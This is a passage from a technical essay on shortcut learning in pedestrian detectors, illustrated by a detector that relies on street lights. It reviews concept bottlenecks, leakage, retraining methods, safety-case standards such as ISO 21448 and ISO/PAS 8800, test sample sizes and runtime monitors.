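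When the training and test images were both synthetic, CPD had no clear advantage over CSOS. The differences amount to only a few of the 2,083 near, clearly visible pedestrians in the synthetic test set. With one ghost detection allowed per ten images, the miss rates correspond to 47 people missed by CSOS and 43 by CPD. With one false alarm of any kind allowed per image, they correspond to 36 for CSOS and 40 for CPD. With a different network for extracting features, CPD missed slightly more of the near pedestrians than CSOS, 3.38% against 3.24%.

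The advantage was larger when the detectors moved from synthetic to real images. CPD also labelled body parts better there, with a 60% overlap between predicted and true parts, compared with 48% for CSOS. This is some evidence that body parts are generalisable concepts, since clustering around them helped most when everything else about the images changed.

An earlier paper, *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2023), reports less favourable results. It uses the more common log-average miss rate, which counts all false alarms. When trained on real images, the concept-based detector had a miss rate of 14.2%, compared with 9.0% for the version with ordinary body-part labelling, and it failed to label heads at all. When trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones, it did better than that version with an optional module (34.0%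 against 35.6%) but worse without it (41.0% against 36.4%).

Learning from unlabelled real images helped much more than the concept vectors did. ConDA uses a detector trained on synthetic images to label the real ones. Centres with a confidence above 0.6 count as pedestrians, those between 0.1 and 0.6 are ignored, and anything lower counts as background. The detector then trains on both sets of images. This could reinforce a shortcut, because if the first detector gives a person on a dark road a confidence of 0.05, that person is labelled as background. The Cityscapes images show streets in daylight, so the results can't show whether this happens at night.

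### Checking each box for body parts

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a separate model to check its boxes. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses a small concept bottleneck as the checker. It crops each box that the detector labels "person" and scores the crop for a head, arm, torso, leg and hand, as well as for five parts of a car. It uses these scores to classify the crop as a person or a car, and raises an alarm if its classification differs from the detector's.

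Since the checker receives only the crop, it can't use a street light outside the box. Keser and colleagues also added a filter that responds to edges and largely ignores colour and brightness. On normal images, the filter slightly reduced accuracy for people, from 89.3% to 87.4%. When they changed the brightness, accuracy fell to 33.9% without the filter but only to 85.7% with it.

The researchers first tried the checker on the detector YOLOv5, without adapting it to the new images. The checker rejected only 4% of about 3,000 boxes that seemed to contain no person. The researchers then inspected more than 50 of the boxes it had accepted and found that in most cases the labels were missing or inaccurate, so the checker was often right to accept them.

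Next they tested the checker on SqueezeDet, a detector trained on the driving dataset KITTI. Before any adaptation, the checker caught 1% of the false pedestrian detections. After further training on examples of SqueezeDet's correct and incorrect boxes, it caught 95%. Of its alarms, 72% were justified and 28% were for correct boxes, so a car that ignored every box the checker rejected would sometimes ignore a real pedestrian.

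The extra training also weakens the claim that the checker relies on body parts. The new labels marked boxes only as correct or incorrect, with no information about body parts, so the meaning of the "leg" score could have changed. Keser and colleagues report the accuracy of the concepts only for the checker before the extra training.

Like the rule in CPD, the checker only examines boxes that already exist. The main danger of the street-light rule is that it misses people on unlit roads, and the checker could not catch those misses because there would be no boxes to examine.

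### When a "leg" score contains more than legs

Even a true bottleneck can let a shortcut through, because a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than whether a leg is present. Suppose the "leg" unit gives these scores:

| Crop | "Leg" score |
|---|---|
| Leg, street light | 0.95 |
| Leg, no street light | 0.85 |
| No leg, street light | 0.15 |
| No leg, no street light | 0.05 |

A tester who counts every score above 0.5 as a leg will find the unit perfectly accurate, even if legs score above 0.9 only when a street light is also present. But if the second half of the model requires a score above 0.9, it will detect a pedestrian only when there is a street light, a problem researchers call leakage.

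Margeloiu and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage in a model that graded arthritis from knee X-rays. They trained a separate model for each of ten concepts, with only that concept in the bottleneck. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from each concept's true value.

| Input to the prediction | Typical error with one concept | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
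| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

With joint training, each model graded the X-rays far better than its one concept allows, so its score must have contained other information about the grade. Independent training largely prevented this and reduced accuracy only slightly when the bottleneck had all ten concepts. Keser and colleagues trained their checker jointly, so its scores may contain extra information too. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on would also remove most of this extra information.

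Neither remedy helps if the unit recognises legs by the wrong evidence. If legs and street lights usually occur together in the training images, the "leg" unit can learn to respond to the light. In the experiment by Heidemann and colleagues, a network learned one shape and used it to predict another that always appeared with it. A detector with a bottleneck can therefore still depend on the street light, using it to predict the leg label instead of predicting the pedestrian label directly.

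Part detectors sometimes report parts that are not there. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021) tested detectors on photographs of bicycles with absent or hidden parts. Faster R-CNN, a common design, reported 32% of the missing parts as present. A leg detector might likewise report legs behind a parked car because the rest of the person is visible. That would be a reasonable inference, but it would not be independent evidence of a person.

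Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps for a model that identified birds. The heatmaps for the concept "leg colour" did not highlight the leg, even with independent training. They suspect that the heatmap methods may be unsuited to bottlenecks, so this is weaker evidence than the X-ray result.

### Correct answers from the wrong concepts

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, so some designers label only the final answer and supply a logical rule that connects it to the concepts. The network then has to learn the concepts itself. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the network can get these concepts wrong even with perfect data and a correct rule.

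Their main example is a car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data show only whether the car should stop or go.

| Scene | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |
| Neither | neither | neither | go |

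A network that swaps the two concepts gets every action right and always satisfies the rule, so training does not penalise the swap. Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a model gives accurate answers that comply with the rule but attaches the wrong meaning to the concepts.

The mistake matters when the rule changes. They imagine an emergency in which the car may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights would then drive on towards a person. Even before the rule changed, its explanations would be wrong, because it would report a red light whenever it stopped for a pedestrian.

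The same thing happens in arithmetic. If a network learns from pairs of handwritten digits and their sums, and 4 and 5 appear only together, it can read them as 3 and 6 and still get the correct sum of 9.

For a pedestrian detector, the rule might be that a person is present if there is a head or a leg. If the training data label only whole people, the network could use its "head" output for every visible body part and its "leg" output for street lights. Its accuracy would then be limited by how closely street lights correlate with pedestrians, and it would label street lights as legs. Body-part labels, which Feifel's detectors have, largely rule this out. Leakage and correlated training images remain the more likely problems.

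### Changing the weights of the training examples

Developers who want to keep an existing detector can change its training data instead. The simplest method is to give the rare combinations more weight. For the four groups of invented crops to count equally, each exception needs 19 times the weight of an ordinary crop (4,750/250).

The small detector from the discussion of gradient starvation shows why balancing the groups works. With balanced groups, the street light predicts a pedestrian correctly only half the time, so the initial gradient on the street-light weight is zero instead of 0.45. That weight never changes, and the detector learns only from limbs.

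After each step, worst-group training multiplies every group's weight by e^(γ·loss), where γ is a small constant, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If γ is 0.1 and the loss stays at 3 on the two groups of exceptions and 0.05 on the ordinary groups, then after ten steps each group of exceptions has a weight of about 0.475 and each ordinary group about 0.025. As the detector improves on the exceptions, their loss falls and the weights stop shifting.

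Both methods can fail in a large network. Once the network has memorised the 500 exceptions, their gradient is close to zero, and multiplying it by 19 still leaves it close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested worst-group training on Waterbirds and two other tasks. They had to combine worst-group training with a stronger penalty on large weights or with stopping early. The combination raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

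Retraining only the last layer on balanced data limits how much the network can memorise, and it worked well for the transformer that Le and colleagues trained on skin images. But it can help only if the earlier layers already encode limbs in a form the last layer can use.

In a detector, the groups must consist of people and places within images rather than whole images, since one photograph may show one person under a light and another in the dark. Developers also need labels for which pedestrians are near a street light. The SHIFT method described in the previous section avoids these group labels by removing internal features that a person judges irrelevant.

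### Retraining on edited images

Counterfactual edits can supply combinations that are rare in the real data. For the invented crops, developers could erase the street light from 4,500 copies of crops with a pedestrian and add one to 4,500 copies of crops without a pedestrian. Each of the four groups would then have 4,750 crops, and the light would no longer predict the label. When Shetty and colleagues retrained models on their images with objects removed, the models did better on objects in unusual contexts and about as well as before on ordinary images.

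However, this recipe could teach the network a new shortcut. Erasing occurs only in crops that show a pedestrian, and pasting only in crops that don't. If the editing tool leaves any detectable traces, the network can stop relying on street lights and instead rely on those traces, which would be perfectly reliable in training. To prevent this, developers should make both kinds of edit equally often in both classes and include placebo edits, such as erasing a drainpipe.

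Less realistic edits can also help. In *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts*, the researchers covered backgrounds and body parts in synthetic images with random textures, so that shape became the most dependable clue. They also varied brightness, contrast and blur. Together with another change to the training, these edits lowered the concept-based detector's log-average miss rate on real images from 34.0% to 28.7%. At one false alarm per image, the detector missed 13.1% of pedestrians, down from 21.5%. The random textures would also make it harder for a detector to use trouser fabric as a shortcut.

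### Masking the background

A more drastic method hides the entire background, as *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* proposes for robots. In pedestrian detection, *Part-Level Convolutional Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* uses a map of visually prominent regions to remove background such as lamp posts and trees.

Masking the background is difficult because something has to decide what counts as background. An instruction to pick up a cup identifies the object that matters to a robot, but a pedestrian detector has to find the people first. If the model that makes the mask misses someone in the dark, the mask hides that person from the detector. The labelled boxes can provide the mask during training, but then the detector learns from images unlike those it will receive on the road.

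Masking the background also removes useful context, such as the pavement under a distant, blurred figure. Masking it in only some of the training images is a compromise that lets the detector learn to use context when it is available without depending on it.

### Retraining on broken rules

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) retrain networks on images that break a logical rule about concepts. Their method builds on adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an image that make a network give a wrong answer. In standard adversarial retraining, developers add the altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data.

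An ordinary attack alters an image of a stop sign to change the network's answer, "stop sign". The new attack alters the image to break a rule, such as "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". The rule is broken if the network no longer recognises an octagon but still answers "stop sign", which shows that the network doesn't need the octagon to reach its answer.

To search for these images, the method needs a number that measures how well the network obeys the rule. The rule is equivalent to "it is octagonal or it is not a stop sign". If o and s are the network's scores for "octagonal" and "stop sign", one way to calculate the truth of the rule is

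truth = max(o, 1 − s).

For o = 0.9 and s = 0.95, the rule has a truth value of 0.9. If the attack lowers o to 0.1 and leaves s unchanged, the truth value falls to 0.1. The search follows the gradient of this truth value, as an ordinary attack follows the gradient of the network's answer.

The concept scores come from linear probes attached to the trained network. Dankworth and colleagues fitted the probes to 7,227 artificial signs that combined shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. This prevented a probe for "octagonal" from recognising the word "STOP" instead of the shape.

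To plant a shortcut, the researchers added a 5 × 5 pixel patch to images of German traffic signs, using a different colour for each type of sign. They then retrained the networks on equal numbers of normal and altered images. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. As a control, they ran their attack in the wrong direction, so that the altered images obeyed the rules better.

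| Network | Before retraining | Standard attack | Rule-breaking attack | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The vision transformer improved from 0.132 to 0.939, but nearly all of this gain came from retraining on altered images of any kind, since even retraining with the wrong-direction attack reached 0.925. The rules added about 0.013 over the standard attack, a small gain but probably more than the variation between the five training runs would explain.

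The planted shortcut was probably easy to remove. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may be enough to turn the patch for one type of sign into the patch for another. Training on such images makes the patch an unreliable cue. A street light has a shape and a position as well as a colour, so small changes to pixel values might not disguise it. Dankworth and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for more realistic shortcuts.

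Rule-based retraining also gave less protection against ordinary attacks than standard retraining did. On images altered by the standard attack, the vision transformer scored 0.676 after rule-based retraining and 0.885 after standard retraining.

Dankworth and colleagues warn against treating compliance with rules as proof that a detector has stopped using the shortcut. A rule such as "if there are legs, there is a pedestrian" is satisfied whenever the network detects no legs, so a detector that used only street lights and never recognised a leg would comply with it on every image.

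Adding the reverse rule, "if there is a pedestrian, there are legs", would expose that detector but not every shortcut. Suppose a probe recognises legs perfectly, and every pedestrian in the invented crops has visible legs. A detector that follows the street-light rule would then satisfy both rules on 9,500 of the 10,000 crops, because street lights and legs nearly always occur together there. Compliance of 95% would look like good evidence that the detector relies on limbs, although limbs had no influence on its output.

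### Testing the repaired detector

Developers have to test a repair on data they did not use to make it or to choose between versions. Feifel's results show how much the choice alone can matter. Training produces many intermediate versions of a detector, and developers usually keep the one that scores best on a validation set. In one comparison, the basic detector missed 2.61% of near pedestrians when the version was chosen by the usual score. After retraining, with the version chosen by the same measure that the table reports, it missed 1.16%. Both figures come from the same 500 images. Some of the improvement may be real, since the new measure focuses on the pedestrians who matter most, but measuring how much would require a third set of images.

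ConDA has the same issue. It learned from unlabelled real images, but its final version was chosen using labelled real images, which were also the test images.

New test images should come from different streets and recording sessions. If the repair used edited images, the test should include unedited photographs of people on unlit roads, or at least images edited with a different tool. Otherwise, a detector that had learned to recognise traces of editing could pass.

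When Dankworth and colleagues retrained networks but kept their concept probes fixed, some probes became less accurate, especially those for symbols in VGG-16. A "leg" probe fitted before a repair may no longer detect legs afterwards, so the tester should fit a new one before judging what the repaired detector encodes.

Finally, a detector can still learn another shortcut after a successful repair. In the small detector, balancing the street lights reduces their initial push to zero. But if pavements also match the label on 95% of crops and are as easy to detect, they still get a push of 0.45, nine times the push from limbs. A tester who checked only the street light would conclude that the repair had worked, even though the detector would go on to learn the pavement.

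## What evidence would a safety case need?

Before a company lets a pedestrian detector control a car's brakes, it should make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. A test score or a heatmap is useful in a safety case only if the developers state which claim it supports and why.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that the car is acceptably safe on a certain set of roads. The subclaims below it should together establish it, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report. The usual notation, Goal Structuring Notation, also has boxes for assumptions. If one of them reads "the car drives only on lit streets", readers can see that the argument does not cover unlit country roads.

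### Correct concepts as a separate claim

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, draw such a tree for a neural network in a car. They divide the main claim by hazard, and each hazard by the network faults that could cause it. Developers must then show that these faults are unlikely, and that the rest of the system prevents, detects or limits any that remain.

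Three subclaims support the claim that faults are unlikely: that the network performs safely on a representative test set, that it is robust to small changes in its input, and that it uses correct concepts and relations. Schwalbe and Schels include the third because they consider the range of possible images too complex to rely on the first two alone.

They split it again, into whether the network uses essential concepts and whether it reasons sensibly. For a pedestrian detector, "leg" could be an essential concept, and they give "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" as an example of a sensible rule. Concept analysis and heatmaps would provide evidence about the concepts. Rules extracted from the network, or a formal proof that it obeys given rules, would provide evidence about the reasoning. In a small experiment, they located the digit 3 in the activations of a traffic-sign classifier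 with an average overlap of up to 0.47.

That experiment shows that the classifier encodes the digit, but the subclaim is that the network uses it, so a safety case would also need the results of changing the activations. A detector that requires both legs and a street light still uses an essential concept, so the developers should state separately that the detector does not depend on irrelevant ones. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes one check for such dependence, the comparison of concept vectors for people of different sizes described earlier.

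For street lights, part of the tree might look like this:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians on unlit roads | Miss rate for independent pedestrians on real unlit roads |
| A street light in view does not affect its output | Edited images with equal brightness, and placebo edits |
| It encodes limbs and uses them | Probes fitted to balanced images, then changes to the activations |
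| The car copes with the remaining misses | Tests of the detector, other sensors and brakes together |

### What the standards require

Of the three most relevant documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), two cover different sources of hazards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. A street-light shortcut belongs under ISO 21448 because nothing in the car is broken.

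*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains the chain of causes that ISO 21448 uses. A triggering condition (here, an unlit road) activates a weakness in a component (reliance on street lights). The component then gives a wrong output (no box around the pedestrian), which may lead to dangerous behaviour (the car does not brake). Developers also have to show that the remaining risk from scenarios they do not know about is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system on the road.

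The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) says detailed requirements are not possible because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. The document instead sets out principles for building an argument for each project. It focuses on machine learning but, according to ISO, not on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) also note in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that it does not specify the safety requirements an AI system must meet.

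In January 2025, the British standards body BSI published a guide by Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Its listed requirements include evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". This requirement arguably covers reliance on street lights, which would be an unintended property. But none of the listed requirements obliges developers to show which concepts a network uses. Evidence about these concepts seems to be one acceptable but optional way to support the safety argument.

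The guide's worked example leaves it out. A stop-sign detector has to recognise signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. Its mean average precision must be at least 0.90, and must remain so under different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage and obstruction. The evidence covers the detector's data, performance and robustness.

A similar list for pedestrians would include darkness, but it might not separate dark places with a street light from those without one. The average for dark images could then hide the shortcut, as the overall accuracy did in the table of four groups.

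### Lists of things that can go wrong

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, list 14 safety concerns about neural networks in automated driving, in four groups that cover the open world, the data, the properties of networks, and testing. They start from causes because the same error can need different remedies depending on its cause. If a detector misses someone at night because the image is too dark, a better camera may help, but if it misses them because it relies on seeing a street light, it needs different training data.

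A street-light shortcut would fall under several of the concerns that Abrecht and colleagues raise. One is bias in the data. Another is brittleness, which they illustrate with a network that detected a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar over the picture. A third is that people cannot understand how a network reaches its output, so developers can do little more than test it statistically as a black box. A fourth is the mismatch between what developers intend and what training produces. Abrecht and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well and still have completely different faults, as the limb rule and the street-light rule do.

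Zeller and Schnitzer, of Siemens, used a list of 22 concerns to build an argument for a driverless regional train that must detect obstacles on the track. They broke each relevant concern into smaller goals and gave each goal a checkable requirement, usually a threshold. Choosing the thresholds took expert judgement, because it is often unclear how much a concern affects the safety of the whole train. This is a particular problem for concept evidence, since nobody knows how accurate a "leg" probe must be to keep the number of missed pedestrians acceptable.

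Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing explanation methods adequate for the concern "lack of explainability". This looks optimistic, because several such methods failed to expose the fault in the experiments with planted artefacts described earlier. They could not demonstrate a solution for other concerns, including the gap between synthetic and real data, and unreliability in rare or difficult cases. A pedestrian on an unlit road may be one of those cases, and simulated images are one of the main ways to test for it.

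### An argument built on concept bottlenecks

In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) build concepts into the safety argument from the start. They consider a car that returns control to the driver when it sees a roadwork sign. Developers would normally require the network to find a certain share of these signs. Costa de Araujo and colleagues add the same kind of requirement for four concepts: the white background, the red border, the triangular shape and the construction symbol.

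The network has a concept bottleneck with 43 concepts and rounds each concept score to 0 or 1, which limits leakage. Over 50 training runs, it averaged 97.3% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. It therefore made about three times as many errors, which is a serious drawback in a safety case.

In return, the errors are easier to understand. The best version missed a single roadwork sign. It recognised every concept except the construction symbol, and the remaining concepts matched a "yield" sign. The car can also check rules while driving, for example that every sign has exactly one main colour and one shape. These rules would have flagged a case where the network labelled a priority-road sign "no entry" without recognising any colour or shape.

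Of 12,630 test images, the network got the label and all the concepts right in 12,288, and got the label right but at least one concept wrong in 57. Costa de Araujo and colleagues find cases like those 57 particularly worrying. But the 12,288 fully correct cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers assigned concepts to types of sign rather than to individual images. Every roadwork sign therefore has the same concepts, and a network that recognised the whole sign in some other way and then output the matching list would score just as well.

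The network can therefore still use a shortcut to infer the concepts from the image, a problem that Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge for correlated concepts. They also expect pedestrians to be more difficult than signs, because a pedestrian's features are harder to define.

### A complete safety case for a simulated car

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the network in SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 documents and other items. SMIRK is meant only for country roads in clear daytime weather, with at most one pedestrian and no other objects or traffic.

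These limits exclude the street-light problem. Narrowing the permitted conditions is a legitimate way to deal with a shortcut, provided the car can detect when it has left those conditions.

The limits also created something close to another shortcut. Since the simulated roads were otherwise empty, a detector could treat anything that stood out as a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues had to add training images of a cylinder before the detector could distinguish people from simple shapes. In later tests, it still mistook some pyramids for pedestrians. A second network, an anomaly detector that rejects anything too unlike the training images, removed these errors.

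This second network reduced false alarms within 80 metres from 0.21 to 0.015 per 100 images, but it raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. That still met the requirement of at most 7%. Across all distances, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the only adult man in these test images, a construction worker. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected him for his appearance.

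The safety case contains results by distance, walking speed, obstruction, sex and age, but no evidence about which features the detector uses. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided all but two collisions. Zeller and Schnitzer remark that the argument is huge even for such restricted conditions, and that it is unclear whether the argument is complete.

### How many pedestrians a test needs

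Suppose a tester finds 250 pedestrians with no street light nearby, and the detector misses none of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the pedestrians are independent, the probability of seeing no misses among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

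For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 250 pedestrians, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1.2%.

To show that the miss rate is below 0.01%, the tester needs 3/0.0001 = 30,000 pedestrians with no misses. If the detector misses one, the tester needs about 47,000. In the invented data, the tester would have to search through 600,000 pedestrians to find 30,000 with no street light nearby.

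Repeated testing weakens the result. A detector with a true miss rate of 1.2% has a 5% chance of passing the test with 250 pedestrians. If developers test ten such detectors and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Abrecht and colleagues warn that repeated testing leaks information from a test set even when developers never see the images.

Video frames are much easier to collect than pedestrians, but a detector that misses a person in one frame will often miss them in the next. If each person appears in m frames and the misses in any two of those frames have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are worth only about

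n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent observations. Take 30,000 frames that show 300 people for 100 frames each. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 594 observations, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.5% instead of 0.01%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 300, and the limit is 1%. A test with no misses gives no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count people.

SMIRK shows how much depends on what the tester counts. Its final test images contain 202,712 views of a pedestrian, recorded at ten frames per second. They come from 1,848 simulated scenes with only three human figures. If the detector had missed nobody, these would be the upper limits:

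| What counts as one observation | Number | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 202,712 | 0.0015% |
| Scene | 1,848 | 0.16% |
| Human figure | 3 | 63% |

The relevant count is the number of scenes when a pedestrian looks like one of the three figures but walks along a different path. It is closer to the number of figures when the pedestrian looks different, and the construction worker shows that appearance can matter. Borg and colleagues did at least use different figures for training and testing, so their test gave some evidence about detection of new people.

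Shortcuts make misses more correlated across frames. Hawkins's stop-sign detector is allowed to miss a sign in 5% of frames because the car gets several chances to see it. If the misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. But a detector that needs a street light could miss the same person in every frame. A limit on repeated misses within a sequence, which SMIRK also has, is therefore a better safeguard than an average over frames.

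All these limits apply only to pedestrians like those in the sample. If all 250 come from one dark park, the result is weak evidence about country roads.

### Whether testing behaviour is enough

Hawkins's example and the SMIRK safety case rest on what the detector does. Schwalbe and Schels also want evidence about how it does it.

The best argument for relying on behaviour is that harm comes from a detector's output, whatever features produced it. A detector that finds people on every kind of road is safe even if nobody understands its features, and one that relies on limbs can still miss people. Tests on unlit roads give a miss rate that developers can compare with a target, but nobody can convert a concept score into a miss rate. Methods for looking inside a network also make mistakes, such as attributing a detection to street lights when it depended on limbs. Once someone suspects that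 a detector relies on street lights, testing it without them is more direct than looking inside.

The first reason to seek evidence about mechanism is that some conditions go untested. Hawkins lists six features of the surroundings with three or four levels each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some of these may never occur, but testing each with 250 independent signs would require 432,000 signs. Even if the network missed none of them, we could conclude only that its miss rate in each combination was below 1.2%. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images. Adding five yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a street light or a crossing, would raise the number of signs needed to nearly 14 million.

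Developers therefore need a reason to assume that good performance in the tested conditions will carry over to others. Good test results are not enough, because the street-light rule can do well in the same tests. One sufficient reason would be that the detector recognises limbs, since people have limbs wherever they are. ISO 21448 requires developers to consider unknown scenarios, which makes this gap in the evidence hard to ignore.

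But evidence about mechanism also comes from a limited set of images. If removing the street-light direction from the activations doesn't change the network's detections on 500 lit streets, it might still change them in the dark. Such evidence extends to new conditions only if the network works in much the same way there, which the developers would also have to check.

For now, only behavioural tests can support a claim about the miss rate. Evidence about concepts is more useful for choosing which conditions to test and for rejecting a detector whose good score depends on street lights. It can also make it more plausible that a test result will hold elsewhere, but developers cannot use it to estimate how many people the detector will miss there.

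### Other sensors and monitors

The detector is one part of the car, so a safety case can rely partly on other sensors. How much they help depends on how the car combines them. Suppose a camera with its detector misses 5% of pedestrians, a radar misses 2%, and their misses are independent. The car then misses 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of pedestrians if it brakes when either sensor reports one, but 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% if it brakes only when both do.

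Suppose the detector detects pedestrians only near a street light and the road has none. The car that needs only one report still has the radar and misses 2% of pedestrians, while the car that needs both misses all of them. SMIRK needs both, since its camera network decides whether an object the radar has detected is a pedestrian. Requiring both reduces unnecessary braking, which Borg and colleagues also consider dangerous because the driver cannot counteract it.

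A monitor that runs while the car drives can also help. But SMIRK's anomaly detector, like the box checker described earlier, cannot find a missed person because it examines only what the pedestrian detector has already marked as a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image. That seemed promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, which are outside the car's permitted conditions, but it did not work for rejecting simple shapes.

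Schwalbe developed a monitor that could catch missed pedestrians. It uses concept probes attached to the network to check rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If the probes find eyes or legs where the detector has drawn no box, the monitor can raise an alarm. In experiments, it found a substantial number of errors. The monitor would suit a detector that encodes limbs but relies on street lights, because the probes could read information that the detector doesn't use. It would not help if the network fails to encode limbs in the dark, and it depends on the same camera as the detector.

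Developers can also look for misses after the car is on the road, or in what Zeller and Schnitzer call shadow mode, where the detector runs in the background without controlling anything. If the car saves images only when the camera network detects a pedestrian, the recordings will leave out the people the network missed. The car could capture some of them, including people on unlit roads, by saving images whenever the radar finds a moving object that the camera network does not recognise.
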